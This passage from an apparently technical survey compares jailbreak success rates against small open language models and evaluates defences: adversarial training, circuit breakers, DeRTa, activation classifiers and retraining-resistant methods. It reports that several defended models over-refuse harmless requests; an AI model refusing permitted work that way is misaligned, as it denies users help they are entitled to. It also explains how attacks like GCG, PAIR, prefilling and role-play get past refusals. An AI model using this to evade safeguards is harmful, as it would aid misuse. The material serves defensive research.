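A model's vulnerability to single-message attacks poorly predicted its vulnerability to attacks in conversations. Single-message attacks succeeded equally often against Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b, but the success rates for the two models differed by 14.5 points in conversations. Gemma was the fourth most vulnerable model to single-message attacks but the least vulnerable in conversations.

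Chang and colleagues attribute these differences to the developers' priorities. They interpret the companies' technical reports as showing that Google and OpenAI put more weight on safety, while Meta and Mistral AI left more of the safeguards to whoever deploys the model. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of family and size. Gemma had 1 billion parameters and Llama had 70 billion, and Gemma may have resisted long attacks partly because it was too small to follow them. Chang and colleagues recommend that future work compare different sizes from the same family.

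The two columns also measure different things, because the requests differed and a conversation gives the attacker several chances to adjust. Some of the increase would probably appear in any test that allowed repeated attempts, even if the models kept track of earlier messages well.

Tests of newer Mistral models show that a developer can make its models refuse more plain harmful requests without fixing a known weakness. In a small, informal test in 2026, Ministral 8B (December 2025) refused 77% of 30 plain StrongREJECT requests. Mistral Small (March 2026) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (May 2026) refused 93% to 97%, about as many as similar models from other developers.

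A simple role-play framing undid most of this progress. It raised the average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, to between 0.45 and 0.51 on every Mistral model tested, from 3 billion parameters to the company's largest. Five comparison models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, averaged about 0.04 with the same framing. Thirty requests are too few to rank the Mistral models against one another, but enough to show the gap of more than 0.4 between them and the comparison models. The similar scores across sizes fit HarmBench's finding that robustness is stable within model families.

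### Size with and without safety training

HarmBench compared models with 7 billion parameters or more. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) examined a much wider range of sizes and separated the effect of size from that of safety training. They turned base models into classifiers, which sort text into two categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Each attack added text to the input and succeeded if the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Most of the models came from Pythia, a family of research models that have similar designs and were trained on the same text. They ranged from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters.

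Among models without safety training, larger ones were more robust only on some tasks. When Pythia models classified film reviews as positive or negative, GCG succeeded almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam classification, GCG did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about 50 times smaller. On comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

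The results were more consistent for Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training. Howe and colleagues attacked models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on StrongREJECT requests, and GCG's success rate fell with every increase in size. They counted only requests that the model refused before the attack, so the fact that larger models are better at refusing plain requests does not explain the trend.

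The researchers think that larger models benefit more from safety training. Their evidence came from classifiers they trained on successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the prompt to slightly earlier, but no model resisted well when the text came at the start.

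If this explanation is right, size increases the benefit of safety training but cannot replace it. That would explain the weak trend among the untrained classifiers. The explanation fits less well with HarmBench, where safety-trained families showed no benefit from size above 7 billion parameters. The benefit of size may level off around that point, or it may be specific to Qwen2.5 and GCG.

### Small models that fail to follow the attack

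Studies of small models do not show a steady improvement with size either. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and three with 7 or 8 billion. They used five sets of plain harmful requests and five attacks. The results for Qwen2.5 were:

| Qwen2.5 size | Compliance with plain requests | Average success of five attacks |
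|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5B | 7.9% | 34.3% |
| 1.5B | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| 3B | 0.8% | 50.4% |

The larger models refused more plain requests but were easier to attack. An attack that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes succeeded on 28% of requests to the smallest model and 76% to the largest. GCG succeeded on 80% of requests at all three sizes. In the Llama 3.2 family, the average attack success rate rose from 7.4% at 1 billion parameters to 23.5% at 3 billion, while the MiniCPM family showed no clear trend.

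The comparisons within families do not support Yi and colleagues' conclusion that security tends to improve with size. They based that conclusion on a trend across all the models, which mixes the effect of size with differences between families.

An attack may fail because the model is too weak to understand it. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, complied with 63.8% of plain requests, but the five attacks succeeded only 35.2% of the time on average. When Yi and colleagues read its replies, they found many meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, which the judge had counted as harmless. One attack, which draws a forbidden word with keyboard characters, succeeded on 8.9% of requests, probably because TinyLlama could not read the drawing. TinyLlama's low attack success rates are therefore not evidence of effective refusal training.

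Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 63 models from 15 families, with up to 7 billion parameters. They found little correlation between size and vulnerability. The average success rate against Qwen2.5, over plain requests and seven attacks, was 36.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 28.6% at 1.5 billion, 31.9% at 3 billion and 38.9% at 7 billion. The first Gemma models became more robust with size, while SmolLM became less so. Prompts written by people succeeded on 40.6% of requests to the smallest SmolLM model and 71.7% of requests to the largest.

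The researchers suspect that larger models are better at following instructions, including those in an attack. This would work against the benefit that Howe and colleagues found in safety training. Which effect is stronger could depend on how much safety training the model family received and how complicated the attack is.

Models of the same size often differed more in vulnerability than models of different sizes. Among seven chat versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, the average attack success rate ranged from 26.1% to 65.8%. The SFT version of MiniCPM-2B had an average rate of 28.7%, compared with 53.8% for the DPO version. Wang, Xu and colleagues noticed that DPO models often began to refuse and then complied. Preference training appears to have weakened refusals in both MiniCPM and Tülu, whose SFT checkpoint was also its most robust.

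Fine-tuning for another purpose can have an even larger effect on how often a model refuses plain requests. Yi and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Although both are Llama models of the same size, the first complied with 5.9% of plain requests and the second with 47.4%.

The absolute rates in these two studies are not comparable. Yi and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 3B complied with 4.7% of plain requests, while Wang, Xu and colleagues report 27.1%. The second study included questions about legal, financial and health matters, which many models treat as acceptable.

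### The cost of attacking a larger Qwen model

Larger targets also take more computation to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured this for three Qwen2.5 chat models, allowing up to ten attempts, as they did for Tülu. The table gives the compute (in TFLOPs) needed for 50% success on HarmBench, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
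| GCG | 20.0 (99%) | 173.7 (81%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| PAIR | 15.5 (99%) | 33.9 (97%) | 38.9 (97%) |
| Fixed rewordings | 8.2 (99%) | 13.4 (98%) | 22.8 (94%) |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Much of that increase comes from model size, because the 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters and so takes about 15 times as much computation to process the same text. If nothing else contributed to the increase, the attacker needed only about a third more attempts (20 / 15 ≈ 1.3).

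However, each attempt also includes a verdict from an 8B judge, which costs the same whatever the size of the target. On the 0.5B model, the judge accounts for most of the cost of an attempt. With the typical text lengths that the researchers report, a GCG attempt on the 7B model comes to about five times the cost of one on the 0.5B model, instead of 15 times. The increase then splits roughly as follows:

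20 ≈ 5 (cost of each attempt) × 4 (number of attempts)

The exact split depends on the lengths of the texts, but a fourfold rise in attempts fits the fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73%. The 7B model was harder to attack, but the 20-fold figure greatly overstates the difference.

For fixed rewordings, the judge accounts for most of the cost at every model size, so most of the 2.8-fold increase in cost comes from extra attempts. The attacker needed about one attempt per request on the smallest model and two or three on the largest. The extra attempts hardly hinder the attack, which still succeeded on 94% of requests to the 7B model within ten attempts. PAIR's success rate barely changed with model size.

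The larger model's advantage against GCG may also disappear in a longer search. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps instead of ten, and it succeeded on 55.7% of their requests to the 0.5B model and 61.4% to the 7B model. Yi and colleagues found no difference between their three sizes. The studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is not exact, but all three results would make sense if greater size slowed GCG without stopping it.

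Safety training probably contributed to the extra attempts. When Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 classifiers without it, GCG needed a similar number of steps for models of different sizes. Attacking the larger classifiers still took more FLOPs, because every attack has to run the target model.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Size can also matter because larger models are usually more capable. Capability is especially relevant to attacks such as PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts to get past another's refusals. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They used PAIR and TAP, as well as an attack that rewrites requests as persuasive appeals and another that escalates over several messages.

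Safety-trained models often refuse to help with an attack, so the researchers fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals before using them as attackers. The 29 targets ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to closed reasoning models. The researchers tested each attacker-target pair on 50 HarmBench requests and counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts produced a harmful reply. For each pair, they used the result of the most successful attack.

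They measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. The capability gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t is

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

The gap is zero when the two scores are equal and positive when the attacker is more capable. Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a line for each target:

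logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

Converted back into percentages, this line becomes an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. Success is high when the attacker is much more capable than the target, drops steeply as the target catches up and overtakes it, then approaches zero. The median values across targets, excluding some with poor fits, were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. These values predict a success rate of about 31% when attacker and target are equally capable. If the attacker scores 60% on MMLU-Pro and the target 36%, the predicted rate is about 71%. If the scores are reversed, it is about 8%.

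Apart from four exceptions, the target's capability accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target. The curve for Qwen2.5 also matched results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had not used to fit it, even though every attacker was weaker than these targets.

This may help explain why HarmBench found no effect of size. An attacker that is clearly more capable than all of its targets will do well against both the smaller and the larger ones. Greater size protects a model much more when it makes the model more capable than the attacker. This explanation applies only to attacks written by language models, since GCG does not depend on being more capable than the target.

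Capability could also be a proxy for safety training, since more capable models tend to be newer and developers may have spent more on their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU-Pro is a limited measure of defence and suggest using the amount of computation spent on safety training instead, but developers rarely publish that figure.

### The unusually robust early Llamas

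The four exceptions were Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B. All were much more robust than predicted from their MMLU-Pro scores, even against far more capable attackers. The three Llama 2 models differ tenfold in size, so their shared robustness is more likely to come from how Meta trained them than from their size. Later Llama models were closer to the general trend, but still better protected than Qwen2.5.

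Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's tendency to over-refuse protected it. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured over-refusal in Llama-2-7B, which is consistent with this explanation. Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that Meta had trained Llama-3-8B on examples of attacks, but this draws on a guess by Boreiko and colleagues about Meta's training and remains unconfirmed.

The test conditions may also have favoured these models. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, that prompt had made Llama-2-7B much harder to attack. Repeating the comparison without a safety prompt would show how much of the early Llamas' advantage comes from training alone.

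Despite this doubt, the results suggest that heavy safety training can make a small model resist attackers with greater general ability. The training can also make the model refuse harmless requests, as with Llama 2, and it does not protect against every kind of attack. None of the four attacks used the target's token probabilities or gradients, and PRS, which does use token probabilities, almost always succeeded against Llama-3-8B.

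Models without this extra protection should become easier to attack over time, because a downloaded model's capability stays fixed while attackers can switch to better models as developers release them. Against a typical target that scores 40% on MMLU-Pro, the median curve predicts a success rate of about 68% for an attacker scoring 62%, roughly the level of the strongest attacker in the study. For an attacker scoring 85%, it predicts about 95%. The 95% figure extrapolates beyond the attackers that Panfilov and colleagues tested, but their main result implies that success rises with attacker capability.

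### Larger models and more harmful answers

Two models with the same attack success rate can pose very different risks, because a larger model can usually provide more harmful information once refusal fails. HarmBench mostly doesn't measure this difference, because it counts a model's incompetent attempt at a harmful task as a success.

The benchmark's copyright requests are an exception, since attacks on them succeeded more often in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that smaller models could not reproduce the protected text even when they complied. The finding concerns memorised passages, but the same reasoning applies to other harmful requests that need detailed knowledge.

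Wang, Xu and colleagues examined the quality of harmful replies more directly. After successful attacks, several weaker families, including TinyLlama and Dolly, produced fluent but repetitive text. In one example, a TinyLlama model repeated a single general statement about how to hurt someone and gave no practical detail.

A measure of harm therefore has to combine how often an attack succeeds with how useful the replies are. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests to a small model, and the harmful replies average 0.2 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected usefulness per request is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the same attack succeeds on only 30% of requests to a large model, but the harmful replies average 0.8, the expected usefulness is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is twice as high even though the attack succeeds half as often.

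A small model may know too little to help with a difficult technical task but still write fluent insults or false news stories, which take less knowledge. Wang, Xu and colleagues also point out that small models can run on phones and other personal devices, usually without a filter on their replies, and that misuse is harder to trace there than on a company's servers.

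## Training methods meant to protect more than the first tokens

Meta's safety training left Llama-3-8B-Instruct vulnerable to prefilling and to unfamiliar prompt attacks such as PRS. Several groups have tried other kinds of training on the same small models. The simplest uses the recovery examples described earlier, which teach a model to refuse even after a harmful opening. The training methods below use attacks generated during training, disrupt how the model processes harmful text internally, or place refusals throughout the reply. This section also covers a method that changes no weights and checks the reply as the model writes it.

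### R2D2: training against GCG

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is still learning and teaches it to withstand whatever the attack finds. Mazeika and colleagues used a version called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) to produce the GCG-resistant Mistral 7B model mentioned earlier. Speed was the main obstacle, because a GCG search took about 20 minutes per request on one A100 graphics card. They therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks and went on improving them as the model changed:

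1. Draw eight attacks at random from the pool.
2. Run five more steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
3. Compute the losses (the quantities that training tries to make small) and update the weights.
4. After every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Let x be a request with GCG's text added, t the agreeing opening that GCG is aiming for, and s a fixed refusal. Two of the losses are

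L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L_toward = −log p(s | x)

The away loss is 2.3 when the model gives the agreeing opening a probability of 0.9, and only 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. It therefore has a strong effect on openings that the attack has made likely, and little effect once they become unlikely. The toward loss makes the refusal more likely instead. A third loss, ordinary imitation of harmless conversations, is meant to keep the model useful. Training minimises the sum of the three.

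Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to the Mistral 7B base model for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on only 5.9% of requests, well below the rate for Llama 2 given earlier. Longer GCG searches did not help much, since the attack could no longer make the model likely to produce the target opening.

The away loss suppresses that opening, so R2D2 should look best against GCG. Zou and colleagues found much smaller gains against other attacks. PAIR succeeded on 59.9% of requests to R2D2, compared with 69.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. For TAP-T, the rates were 68.7% and 85.8%, and for prefilling, 46.9% and 95.0%. The prefilling result is a real improvement for a method whose losses concern only the start of the reply, but the attack needs no search and still succeeds on nearly half of the requests.

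R2D2 also made the model worse at conversation. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while Zou and colleagues report 7.6 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mazeika and colleagues report 6.5 for the same Mistral model, which would make the loss modest. The higher figure is more plausible, because Mistral AI's own paper reported 6.84 for the previous version. Neither comparison isolates the effect of R2D2, though, because its training started from the base model and used different conversation data.

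### What adversarial training covers and what it costs

A fairer comparison is with Zephyr 7B, which was trained from the same base model on similar data but without adversarial training. *MixAT* (2025) makes this comparison and also includes several forms of adversarial training that require less compute.

Most of these avoid GCG's slow search through real tokens. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) changes the lists of numbers that represent the request, which an ordinary gradient can do quickly. If δ is the change, y a harmful reply and s a refusal, the model learns to minimise

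log p(y | x + δ) − log p(s | x + δ)

for the most damaging δ that the search finds. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same to values between the layers. MixAT first rewords the request as a persuasive appeal and then applies the continuous change to the reworded version.

The table gives each model's attack success rates, the share of XSTest's harmless requests it answered, and its MT-Bench score out of 100.

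| Version | GCG | PAIR | Persuasive rewordings | At least one attack | XSTest answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | 50.2 |
| Zephyr, CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% | 55.5 |
| Zephyr, trained on rewordings only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% | 54.1 |
| Zephyr, MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
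| Llama-3-8B | 47.5% | 67.5% | 45.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 0.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 40.0% | 63.6% | 67.3 |

R2D2 blocked GCG completely, but persuasive rewordings succeeded against it on 65.0% of requests. The version trained only on rewordings showed roughly the opposite pattern, resisting rewordings but not GCG. When an attacker could try every attack, the success rate was 77.5% against both. On Llama-3-8B, CAT sharply reduced GCG's success rate but did not reduce PAIR's, and it halved the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered.

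R2D2 over-refused the most, rejecting two-thirds of XSTest's harmless requests. Zou and colleagues found that it also refused 10.6% of ordinary requests from real users, compared with 2.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was 56.1%, almost the same as Zephyr's 56.2%. The training damaged the model's willingness to answer and its conversational ability much more than its knowledge. MixAT had a better balance on Zephyr, but on Llama-3-8B it cut the share of XSTest requests answered to 40.0% and the MT-Bench score to 55.6.

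The attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used only 40 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. But PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests to R2D2 in this test and on 59.9% in Zou and colleagues' experiment, a gap too large to be explained by the small sample. The reason may be PAIR's configuration, which heavily affects its results, as Maple and colleagues showed for Mistral. In both papers, at least one kind of rewording still beats R2D2 more than half the time.

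Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss around each request in its training set. It can fall short because the search misses the worst case near a request, or because the training set contains nothing resembling the requests that attackers will send. Most research has focused on the search. Past-tense rewordings and translations exploit gaps in the training set, which more searching around the existing requests cannot fill.

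Hu and colleagues' remedy uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write requests that could plausibly have led to a given harmful reply. They generated 1,600 such requests and trained on them with CAT, adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's answers to harmless requests. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B. The generated requests also transferred better than GCG's text to five other models, including two defended versions of Llama-3-8B. This supports their view that models share these gaps.

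### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues wanted a defence that did not depend on predicting the attack. They argued that a model has to represent malware internally while writing it, however the attacker gets it to do so. Their method, circuit breakers, trains the model so that those internal representations become useless for continuing the output.

The training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations on a text x, and h(x) those of the model in training. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

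L_reroute = max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x)))

The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activation point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the original activations were (3, 4), moving them to (4, −3) would bring the cosine to zero, and the max(0, …) stops training from pushing any further. On harmless text, the retain loss penalises any movement at all:

L_retain = ‖h₀(x) − h(x)‖

At step t of T, the two are combined as

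L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_reroute + α(t/2T) × L_retain

where α is a constant. All the weight is on rerouting at the start, and by the end the two losses count equally.

The rerouting loss has no term that rewards refusal, so when the circuit breaker activates, the model may produce nonsense where a refusal-trained model would produce an apology. Zou and colleagues therefore counted garbled replies as well as stock refusal phrases when they measured over-refusal.

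Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed different training data because it already refused harmful requests. Text containing such a request would mostly have activated its refusals, so the researchers removed the request from many examples, leaving only the harmful reply. They also added examples of refusals to the texts used to preserve the model's existing behavior. Training took 150 updates, or about 20 minutes on one A100. R2D2 used nearly 400 times as much GPU time.

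The table sets the results beside those for R2D2, using the same attacks as in the earlier comparison of Llama and Mistral.

| Attack | R2D2 (Mistral 7B) | Mistral-7B-Instruct with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 16.5% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Manual | 14.2% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 21.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TAP-T | 68.7% | 17.5% | 2.1% |
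| PAIR | 59.9% | 23.3% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 7.8% | 11.2% | 2.5% |
| Multilingual | 4.7% | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling | 46.9% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embedding | 46.3% | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Representation | 30.7% | 6.2% | 8.7% |
| **Average** | **31.7%** | **9.8%** | **3.8%** |

Circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama. Most of Llama's improvement was against attacks with access to the model's internals, whose mean success rate fell from 85.5% to 7.2%. The mean for the six prompt attacks fell from 18.7% to 2.6%. R2D2 did better than Mistral with circuit breakers only against the multilingual attack and GCG, which R2D2 had been trained on.

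Circuit breakers differ most clearly from refusal training in how they respond to prefilling. Zou and colleagues examined the Llama model's activations as it processed a prefilled harmful opening. The harmful text triggered the circuit breaker, so the activations had already diverged from the original model's before the model generated any tokens of its own. Circuit breakers also cut harmful compliance from 82% to 14% in the forced function-call test described earlier.

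The protection depended on which harms the training examples covered. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories of harm, and each model was most robust in its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against other harms better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Developers therefore still have to anticipate the kinds of harm, though not every attack.

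Circuit-breaker training had small measured side effects. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama. Refusals of harmless user requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and nearly tripled on Llama, from 2.2% to 6.2%. XSTest was part of the retained text, so it could not serve as a fair test of over-refusal.

Later work found a slightly larger loss in capability. *AnchorRep* (2026) retrained the Llama model from the published recipe, and it scored 0.18 points below the original on MT-Bench. The released checkpoint scored 0.76 points above the original, which is odd for a safety method. *AnchorRep* did not find out why the two differ.

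### How the circuit-breaker results held up

Soon afterward, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported that a stronger attack with internal access succeeded on 100% of requests to both models.

This shows that the figures of 15.7% and 9.6% in the input-embedding row are too low as estimates of what a capable attacker could achieve. It also undermines the broader claim that the defence works against any attack. The attack succeeded just as completely against Llama 2 7B Chat and two other models without circuit breakers, so the test doesn't show whether circuit breakers make such an attack slower or require more compute. Schwinn and Geisler consider this kind of access unrealistic for proprietary models and relevant mostly to open ones, which include Llama and Mistral.

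Schwinn and Geisler did not repeat the prompt attacks, so their work does not overturn the gains reported against those attacks. Other evidence on those gains is mixed. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), which proposes a related defence, GCG succeeded on less than 5% of requests to the circuit-breaker Llama, close to the 2.5% originally reported. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) found much weaker protection against a set of 100 GCG prompts. With circuit breakers, 65% of Llama's replies were safe, and Mistral's share rose from 44% to 74%. The paper promotes a rival method, and its judge may have misread garbled replies, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a 35% failure rate. Schwinn and Geisler also mention that other testers were finding handwritten prompts that worked.

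### The same versions under a pooled attack

An attacker can try several methods in turn, so a defended model should be tested against all of them. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested 33 open models this way, most of them small, in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. The Mistral 7B group included Mistral-7B-Instruct, Zephyr, R2D2, a CAT version and the circuit-breaker model. The Llama-3-8B group included Meta's chat model, a LAT version, the circuit-breaker model and a version tuned for capability.

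The evaluation tested each model on 300 AdvBench requests with six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. Together the attacks produced 727 prompts per request, and one harmful reply to any of them counted as a success. A reply counted as harmful only if both the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 flagged it, which limits the false positives that so many attempts would otherwise produce.

The full set of attacks took about half an hour per request on an H100 graphics card, so the researchers checked whether a faster test would give the same ranking. Compliance with plain requests worked surprisingly well. Its rank correlation with the pooled success rate across model families was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. It also tracked the pooled rate as they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers for 1 to 300 steps.

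This is compatible with the earlier finding that models with similar plain refusal rates can differ widely under attack, because a ranking ignores the size of the gaps between models. Most models complied with less than 5% of plain requests, and several Llama versions with almost none, while their pooled rates differed much more. A set of more than about 50 plain requests can help a developer choose between training checkpoints, but it can't be used to predict how often an attack will succeed on the chosen checkpoint.

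### DeRTa: refusing at every position

In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) sent 800 attack prompts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and noted where its refusals began. The refusal began within the first five tokens in 478 replies and later in only two. They attribute this pattern to safety training data in which the apology always comes first.

Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), has two parts. For a request x, let r be a refusal and h a harmful reply. The loss is

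L = −log p(r | x, h₁ … h_k) − Σ log p("sorry" | x, h₁ … h_(t−1)), summed over every position t in h

The first term uses a recovery example with a harmful beginning of random length k. The second term trains the model to make "sorry" the next token at every position in the whole harmful reply. A harmful reply of 200 tokens therefore gives one position where the model practices switching to a refusal in the first term and 200 in the second. Neither term trains the model to imitate the harmful tokens.

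Yuan and colleagues trained base models on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful ones. They also trained the same base models on the same ordinary instructions and standard refusals, doubling the number of refusal examples to keep the amount of safety data equal. This comparison is much closer to a controlled test than one between two companies' chat models. People judged all the replies.

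| Attack | Mistral-7B, standard | Mistral-7B, DeRTa | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, DeRTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 84.0% | 44.0% | 82.0% | 24.0% |
| AutoDAN | 66.0% | 20.0% | 82.0% | 14.0% |
| GCG | 50.0% | 16.0% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| Handwritten prompts | 9.5% | 4.0% | 17.5% | 4.0% |
| Role play with harmful examples | 34.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Request without the chat format | 82.5% | 7.5% | 93.0% | 6.0% |

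DeRTa lowered the success rate of every attack on both models without training on any of them. The largest drop was for requests sent without the chat format, so that the model treats them as text to continue. Like prefilling, that attack requires control over how the model is run. PAIR remained the most successful attack, especially on Mistral.

An experiment on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 tested the two parts of the loss separately and together. Compared with standard training, recovery examples alone cut the success rate of attacks without the chat format from 95.0% to 25.0% and that of AutoDAN from 74.0% to 36.0%, but PAIR's rate was slightly higher, at 78.0% instead of 76.0%. The second part of the loss, practice at every position, lowered PAIR's success rate to 36.0% on its own and to 24.0% when combined with recovery examples.

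Increased caution could explain part of this. On the 70B model, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought it back to 18.0%. The average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%, compared with 70.6% under standard training, so most of the protection remained without the extra refusals. But the researchers measured over-refusal on the rest of XSTest, so the fix may work less well on other kinds of harmless requests.

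The small models' general ability changed little. On school mathematics, Mistral's score fell from 22.4% to 20.4% and Llama's rose from 43.8% to 46.4%. Scores on a general helpfulness test changed by two points or less.

Yuan and colleagues tried one simple adaptive attack, which failed on every request, but they do not claim that other adaptive attacks would fail. They did not test attacks that suppress a refusal direction. DeRTa might be vulnerable to those attacks because it teaches the model the same word at every position, and Labunets found that uniform refusals concentrate refusal behaviour in fewer directions.

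### Any-Depth Alignment: checking the reply as it grows

As described earlier, the marker that opens the assistant's turn can make a model refuse even hundreds of tokens into a harmful reply. Zhang and colleagues used this observation to build a defence called Any-Depth Alignment, which does not change the model's weights and has two versions.

In the first version, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It copies the conversation, inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software sends it to the user and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and the reply continues. This version involves no training.

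The second version skips the extra writing. It inserts the marker, reads the activations v at that point, and feeds them to a small classifier:

P(harmful) = σ(w · v + b)

Only w and b need training. The loss is −log P for harmful conversations and −log(1 − P) for harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues used 30,000 conversations, sampled at many depths. The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations across several model families, including Mistral.

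Zou and colleagues tried a similar classifier in 2024, which read the activations at each token of the reply. Across five tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their better version let through 6.8% of attacks, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Zhang and colleagues' classifier instead reads the marker, where the signal is clearer.

With the classifier, models stopped nearly all prefilled harmful replies at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, the average success rate of GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP fell from over 50% to 2%. In these figures, an attack counts as blocked if any check raises an alarm, even if the user has already received some harmful text. The tests used standard attacks, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could search for prompts that don't trigger it.

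The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of Gemma's replies to XSTest's harmless requests, and the version that writes ahead wrongly flagged 6.2%. Gemma's own refusals were a bigger problem, at 14.0%. Each classifier check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while an external filter took almost 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

The protection also lasted through retraining, as long as the classifier's checks stayed on. Without them, 50 updates on harmless instructions cut a recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate with 100 prefilled tokens from 90% to 10%, even though the model could still represent harmfulness internally. With the classifier, the rate was still above 99% after 1,000 updates.

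Anyone running a downloaded model can leave out the checks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their method suits a company that serves Llama or Mistral from its own machines, where it addresses much the same risks as an external filter, at lower cost.

### Defences meant to survive retraining

TAR and SEAM are designed to protect against users who have full control of a model and retrain it to be harmful, a threat that R2D2, circuit breakers and DeRTa were not designed for. TAR simulates harmful retraining during its own training and rewards the model for still preferring refusals afterwards. SEAM links harmful and harmless learning, so that retraining on harmful examples damages the model's general ability.

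In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past these defences without retraining the models. The ICML version, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, reports that the attacks' success rate rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

The result shows that a model which survives retraining is not necessarily safe to give to someone who can alter it. The defences still provided some protection. On one set of harmful requests, the most effective single attack succeeded on 85% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 73% for the SEAM version and 26% for the TAR version. Kuo and colleagues did not test R2D2, circuit breakers or DeRTa, and their attacks required control of the model, so their result does not call into question the gains those methods made against prompt attacks.
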